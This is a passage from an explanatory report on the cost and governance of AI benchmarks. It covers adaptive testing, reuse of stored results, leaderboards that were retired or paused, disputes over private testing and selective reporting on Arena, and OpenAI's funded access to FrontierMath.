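The researchers first used the answers of 102 earlier models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. They then estimated the new model's ability after each answer and picked the unused question with the most information:

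information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the estimated chance of a right answer. A question with a = 1 gives 0.25 units of information when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. A question with a = 2 gives one unit when p is 50%, as much as four questions with a = 1 at the same p. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 units give an error of 0.2. The test can stop when the error is small enough. In one example, the test needed about 20 questions early in a model's training and more than 80 midway through.

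The paper reports better results on MMLU with one-fiftieth as many questions, but the average saving across its six benchmarks was smaller. The researchers measured accuracy by using a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another test of the same ability. The predictions were off by an average of 8.8 places with 50 adaptive questions and 9.1 places with 500 random ones, so the adaptive method needed about a tenth as many questions for similar accuracy. With only 10 adaptive questions, the average error was 10.1 places.

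The method also avoided most faulty questions, because these usually separate models poorly. On MMLU, an adaptive set of 100 questions contained 0.01 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

The method works poorly for models that are better than all of the 102. Questions that none of those models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty, even though some may be much harder than others, and a stronger model soon reaches these questions. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the scale regularly with new results. An operator can do that only by running some strong models on far more questions than the adaptive test would choose.

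The experiments tested language models, not agents, during training, and the models had up to 65 billion parameters. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests. The procedure is slow for long agent tasks because each task has to finish before the operator can choose the next one. If each run takes two hours, 50 adaptive runs take more than four days, while an operator with enough machines could run a fixed set in parallel and finish in two hours.

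### Reusing stored results

An operator can also save money by keeping results that are still valid. In the invented budget, rerunning the whole suite on 20 models at two settings after each change to 20 tasks would cost $86,000. Rerunning only the changed tasks would cost $8,400, about 90% less. This adds no prediction error as long as the other tasks and the running conditions are the same.

Organisations can share results too. HAL publishes the outcome of every task, so Ndzomga's study could use records of 242 HAL agent runs that had cost about $46,000. Ndzomga recommends that every leaderboard publish a single file with one row for each agent and task, listing the outcome, model, scaffold and date.

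*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. This is doubtful, because using every result twice would halve the cost, while Ndzomga's filter removed 63% of the tasks. But sharing results has the advantage of not making the scores less accurate.

Some methods use stored results to predict scores that nobody has measured. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, which predicts a new model's missing benchmark scores from older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. The researchers tested it on 27 models, each with more than 20 known scores. For each one, they used data only from models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of its scores, and predicted the rest. With five revealed, the operator would run less than a quarter of the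 benchmarks. Adding a few of the new model's scores improved the predictions more than adding more old models did.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends prediction to stored answers from models that didn't all receive the same questions.

Prediction works best for models that resemble their predecessors, so it can miss the unusual results that make a new test worth running. For example, a method given only Kimi K3.1 Pro's leading score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would probably overestimate its much weaker result on Terminal-Bench-Science. Predicted scores can help an operator decide which tests to run first, but a leaderboard should clearly label them as predictions or leave them out.

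### Platforms that stopped or slowed

Four well-known platforms have closed or cut back since the start of 2025.

| Platform | Supported by | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face, a company | Retirement announced by March 14, 2025 | None given |
| Ai2 leaderboards | Ai2, a nonprofit research institute | Due for archiving at the end of April 2025 | None given |
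| HAL | Foundations and Princeton University | Paused new models by April 2026 | To focus on measuring reliability |
| HELM | Stanford University | Maintenance mode from June 1, 2026 | None given for the change |

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in the summer of 2023, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. Its staff had found published scores almost impossible to reproduce, so they began testing models under one setup. The leaderboard covered more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, which now lists it as archived.

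A post on Hugging Face by burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement and praised the many leaderboards that other groups maintain, because they share the work instead of leaving it to one company. The post doesn't give this as the reason for the closure. Two months earlier, a user had asked whether evaluations had stopped (T145, in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*), and the leaderboard's team replied that its computing cluster was full and evaluations were slower. This shows that demand was high, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face closed the leaderboard to save money.

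The stored results are still useful. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds more than 7,000 datasets from the leaderboard's first version. Hofmann and colleagues used the leaderboard's results to calibrate their adaptive test, published six months after the retirement. But the archive has no results for recent models, so a scale based on it suits current models less each year.

Ai2 announced that it would stop accepting submissions but planned to keep past results on display. Readers can look up old scores in such an archive, but they can't see how a new system compares.

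Princeton University has stopped adding models to the HAL leaderboard because the team is studying how reliably agents behave, according to HAL's note. The leaderboard's 26,597 runs and their logs remain available. Its rankings are already out of date, since the leading entries are models from 2025.

Volunteers now maintain HELM when they have time. They welcome fixes and support for notable new models in the software, but the leaderboards are frozen. They have ended support for research collaborations, citing a lack of "bandwidth". They expect the core software to work for a long time. Tests that depend on outside APIs are more likely to break, and the maintainers advise users to check that a test still works before relying on it.

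### How long different kinds of support have lasted

HELM added evaluations for about three and a half years with university support. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran for less than two years on a company's resources. HAL, whose first paper appeared in 2025, slowed sooner despite grants from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, three sources of Princeton funding, and API credits from OpenAI and Google. The credits reduce the cost of using models but don't pay for engineers or expert reviewers.

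These cases are too few to show that universities are the most dependable hosts, and the platforms differed in purpose as well as funding. HAL's pause also had a research reason. A university team may gain more from studying a new question than from adding another model to an old table, even when it has money for both.

Grants can be better suited to building the first version of a platform than to maintaining it. In the invented budget, a grant of $1.5 million would cover less than two years. Unless someone renews it, the operator has to find other money around the time the first tasks need replacing.

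Companies can pay for upkeep as long as it serves their business. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* discloses that the company Artificial Analysis has outside investors, including Andrew Ng. Artificial Analysis was already testing models in 2025 and had revised its index repeatedly by November 2026. Subscriptions would suit upkeep because customers have little reason to keep paying unless the results stay current. Subscriptions also give the operator a reason to restrict access to detailed data, which would make results harder to reuse.

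Public money can pay for tests that few customers would buy, such as tests of dangerous capabilities. The UK government funds technical work on frontier models through its AI Security Institute, including a study of computing limits. A study like this doesn't need continuous updates as a leaderboard does, so we can't tell from the institute's record how long public funding would sustain a leaderboard.

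## Who controls the platform and its rankings

A platform's operator can move a model up or down a ranking without changing any of the model's answers. The operator chooses which models to test and when, who can see the questions, and whether developers may test models privately and withhold poor results. It also decides which faults to correct, which models to remove, and how much weight each test gets, which can determine the order when scores are close.

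The most detailed study of how an operator used these powers is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examines Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. It combined several sources that covered about two million comparisons, or "battles", and 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, so they had a stake in the rankings, as the paper acknowledges. The study began after Cohere submitted its open-weight model Aya Expanse in October 2024 and noticed that it appeared in few battles. When the team asked Arena about this, it learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model.

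### Private tests and published scores

Arena's released data left out private battles. Singh and colleagues therefore collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, and asked each anonymous model who had made it. If a model's answers consistently named one company, the team attributed the model to that company. This method can misattribute some models, but the differences were large. Meta had 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10, and the startup Reka had one. The team found no private versions from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard.

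A developer could withdraw any of these versions, and Arena would then never publish that version's score. Meta could in principle test 27 versions and release the one voters liked best, and readers would not know about the other 26.

To measure the benefit of submitting several versions of a model, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

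### Why the best of many scores is too high

Take a model whose true rating is 1,200, and let chance move each measured score by a standard deviation of 10 points. That gives a margin of error of about 20 points, similar to the margins in Cohere's test. A single score is right on average, but the highest of several is not:

| Identical copies tested | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
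| 2 | 1,206 |
| 3 | 1,208 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

The copies are identical, so the whole gain is luck, and it shrinks with more votes. With 3,000 votes per copy against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a copy's score falls to about six points, and the best of 50 copies would score about 14 points too high.

In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the best of 27 measured scores will be about 28 points above the family's average. A rival that submits only one version doesn't get this lead. Half of the lead is luck, which fresh votes would remove, and the other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters.

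Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures conflict. The paper's summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The gain can only grow with the number of versions, so at least one figure must be wrong.

### Users' prompts as training data

A developer that serves a model through its own API receives every prompt Arena users send it. If another company hosts the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from the model's battles. Developers therefore get more training data from models that appear more often. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Private testing widened the gap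 because each extra version also receives prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

Old prompts are useful because users repeat them. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January.

The team then tested how much a developer could gain by training on such data. It trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. It then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

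| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell slightly. The extra data apparently taught the model to answer the kind of prompts that Arena's users write, without making it more knowledgeable. The experiment shows what a developer could gain by training on the data, but not that any developer ranked on Arena trained on it for this purpose.

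### Models that disappeared without notice

Arena's software listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, most of them without any announcement. The share was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones. They call open models "far more likely" to disappear, which is strong wording for a gap of eight or nine percentage points.

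A model that stops appearing keeps its old votes while users' prompts change. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but stopped appearing early had little chance to benefit.

Removing one model can also distort the ranking of the others. In a simulation with four models, battles shifted from one type of task to another, and researchers removed one model halfway through. Two of the models then ranked too high and two too low. In another simulation, each of seven models met only some of the others, and four of the seven were ranked in the wrong position. These simulations don't establish that Arena's ranking was wrong at the time.

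### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the paper's claims. It said private testing was not a secret privilege, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test. It also said that, counting vision models, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

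The March rules from LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original leaderboard, limit the public ranking to models that outsiders can use. But in its reply Arena also promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple versions of a model, which suggests that the existing rules weren't clear on this point. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published under the platform's former name, later included such a statement.

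Arena has the stronger case on the size of the lucky gain. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the example above. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the paper's simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary and mixed luck with real differences between versions. Arena considers helping developers find their best version part of a benchmark's job.

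It also noted, correctly, that the scores of Cohere's identical copies had overlapping margins of error. But a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, so the training experiment can't show a 112% gain on the live platform. Singh and colleagues had cited ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. However, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the size of the gain on Arena remains unknown.

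Arena and the paper give similar estimates of how often open models appear. Arena rejected the paper's figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper's estimates for open-weight and open-source models together come to 38.6%.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it most interesting that companies could test dozens of versions and leave the poor scores unpublished, and he was disappointed that Arena had not addressed this. Even if luck adds only 11 points, readers never learn how many versions a company tested to get its score.

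### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known misleading score on Arena appeared in April 2025, when the leaderboard showed a score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The version that people could download was a different model, and collecting more votes would not have made the score apply to it.

Arena said in a statement on April 8 that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for inspection, added the downloadable version to the platform and said it was changing its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that gives the public early access to a model on Arena to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the planned release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard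 until it can test the public version.

### Arena's rules and owners in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena's current rules fully adopt only the last one in this table:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | The developer receives the result privately and can withdraw the model |
| Set a public limit, such as three private versions at a time | Multiple versions, subject to Arena's capacity |
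| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Removal may depend on availability, newer versions, price and score |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every removed model | A public list |

Arena has also kept a public log of changes to its ranking method since July 2025. If it tested a model privately before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough, although the reply to the paper had proposed 2,000. The label matters because a score now needs as few as 1,000 votes, a third of the number in Arena's calculation. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 50 identical copies of a model would score about 25 points too high.

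Arena's wording on battles has become vaguer. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, cited more frequent battles for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The current text still allows adjustments but omits the example. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias scores, but reweighting can't equalise the number of prompts each developer receives.

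Arena has become a large business. It started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue is less secure than subscription revenue would be. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

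Arena's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, and those companies care about their positions. This is a conflict of interest, but not evidence that any ranking is wrong. It also can't explain the unequal treatment Singh and colleagues reported, because Arena launched its paid service after the period they studied.

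An auditor could look for distortion by comparing companies' positions on Arena and on other tests, before and after they became customers. If customers rose only on Arena, and other companies didn't show the same pattern, the auditor would have a reason to examine the votes and the choice of battles. But a customer might have risen honestly, by using the detailed results to improve its answers for Arena's voters.

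### When a funder can see the questions

OpenAI had a more direct conflict of interest in FrontierMath, because it could see most of the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions for all but 50, and was to receive only the problems for those 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the set, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

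Many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems didn't know that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. Epoch AI could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission, which came only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on FrontierMath. An Epoch AI comment in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* says that the contract limited what the organisation could disclose. Epoch AI later wrote that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so more systematically.

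OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 problems with withheld solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the secrecy didn't in itself make the benchmark worse.

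Comparing scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250 can reveal a large distortion, but not a small one. For a model that solves about half of each group, the difference in scores has a standard error of nearly eight points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. Testing a rival's model on both groups could help show whether one is harder. OpenAI could also benefit without training on any problem, for example by choosing among several versions of a model based on their FrontierMath scores. If the chosen version were better at both groups, comparing the two scores would not reveal the advantage.

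Exclusive access also limits who can find errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. Other developers therefore can't check most of the reference answers used to score their models.

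Funders can have influence without seeing any secret questions. Epoch AI disclosed that Google DeepMind funded its work on linking benchmarks. Google DeepMind could have favoured its own models through the choice of benchmarks, for example by including more image tests, where Gemini models are relatively strong. There is no evidence that this happened. Epoch AI published an implementation of the method, so an outsider can repeat the calculation with different benchmarks and see whether Google's models rise or fall.

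OpenAI and Google donated API credits to HAL, but Princeton University's list of leaders shows no obvious benefit to them. Anthropic, which isn't among the listed donors, has models in 16 of the 27 top-three places across nine benchmarks, while OpenAI has 11 and Google has none. Credits might still influence which models a team can afford to test, which a list of leaders wouldn't show.

### Platforms run by public bodies

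Governments can pay for testing without taking money from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute supports Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of benchmarks for its Inspect software. Outsiders contribute to the collection. The host of a shared collection of test code has less power than the host of a leaderboard, because anyone can run the tests and publish the results. But the collection's host still decides which benchmarks to include and which corrections to accept.

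The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models itself. In 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI doesn't depend on DeepSeek or the American companies for revenue, but the US government has an interest in how American companies compare with Chinese ones. Government-run platforms therefore need to be as open about their methods and corrections as private ones.

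### What each remedy would have prevented

The episodes above had different causes, and no single remedy would have dealt with all of them.

| Remedy | What it would have changed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Readers would have known which models had left Arena | Private testing and unequal access to prompts |
| Equal limit on private versions | Meta could not have tested 27 at once | A smaller gain from choosing the best |
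| Publication of every score | Companies could not have hidden poor results | Unequal access to prompts |
| Formal appeals | Cohere could have demanded a decision about its few battles | Problems that no developer had noticed |
| Outside audit | An auditor could have counted private versions directly | Any fault that Arena declined to fix |
| Disclosure of funders | FrontierMath's contributors would have known about OpenAI | OpenAI's access to the answers |

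A limit of three versions would cut the gain from luck in the earlier example from 20 points to about eight. But if the limit applied only to versions tested at the same time, a company could still test 27 in nine rounds of three. Singh and colleagues therefore also suggest a limit for each model launch. Publishing every score would do more to prevent selective reporting, though companies might then stop submitting experimental models.

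Informal appeals succeed for some developers. HAL retested Claude Opus 4.5 after Anthropic's tip, and ARC Prize began reporting two scores after OpenAI's criticism. Both complaints had merit, but a small laboratory may not have the contacts or public attention to get the same response. Cohere raised its concerns with Arena in November 2024. Arena promised consistent sampling in a policy published the following month, but Cohere's team still saw large differences afterwards. An appeals procedure therefore needs a deadline, published reasons and someone outside the operator to settle disputes.

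Arena says anyone can audit its leaderboard with its open-source ranking code and the data it releases. But those releases once omitted the private battles, so Singh and colleagues had to collect their own battles and ask anonymous models to identify themselves. An auditor with access to the raw records could count the private versions, check how often each model appeared and recalculate the scores, without publishing users' conversations.

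*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes the more radical step of taking control away from a single operator. Its prototype, PeerBench, runs secret tests under supervised conditions. Contributors regularly supply new tests, and reviewers see a small sample of the live ones and rate their quality. Better-rated tests count for more in the model ranking. Contributors and reviewers build reputations and can lose a deposit if they break the rules. PeerBench publishes tests when it retires them so that outsiders can check them for errors.

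This design would have made it harder for one company to commission and own most of a benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. It would also have let outsiders check old questions, though only after they had affected the ranking. However, reviewers gain influence by agreeing with the consensus, so a company that recruited enough of them could shift the consensus in its favour. A reviewer who spotted a fault others had missed could also lose influence. Somebody also has to run the central server and decide who may take part.

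A platform can let its users write tests without giving them control of the platform. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, by Aaron and Risdal, explains that users of Kaggle, a data science site, can design, run and share benchmarks. Google owns the site and also makes the Gemini models, which compete on such tests.
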